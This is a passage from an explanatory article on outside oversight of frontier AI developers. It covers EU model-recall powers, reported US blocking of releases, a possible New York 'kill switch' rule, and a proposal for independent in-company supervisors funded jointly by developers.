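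Governments already have some power to stop AI models. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the United States, the policy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, American developers already face an outside veto but have no published standards to work towards or challenge. ARI wants Congress to set minimum federal standards for developers' safety frameworks. New York's governor has said that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). A law would still have to settle who may use such a switch.

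Rosenbacke and colleagues would start without legislation. They propose a supervisor inside each company with an employee's access and the power to stop the actions on the published list. Participating developers would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no company paid or could dismiss its own supervisor. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the idea. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that independence isn't enough. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

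An outside supervisor would also depend on people inside the company, who could soften a warning before passing it on. A safety officer could prevent that, even without a veto, if they saw the original result and could send it straight to the supervisor.
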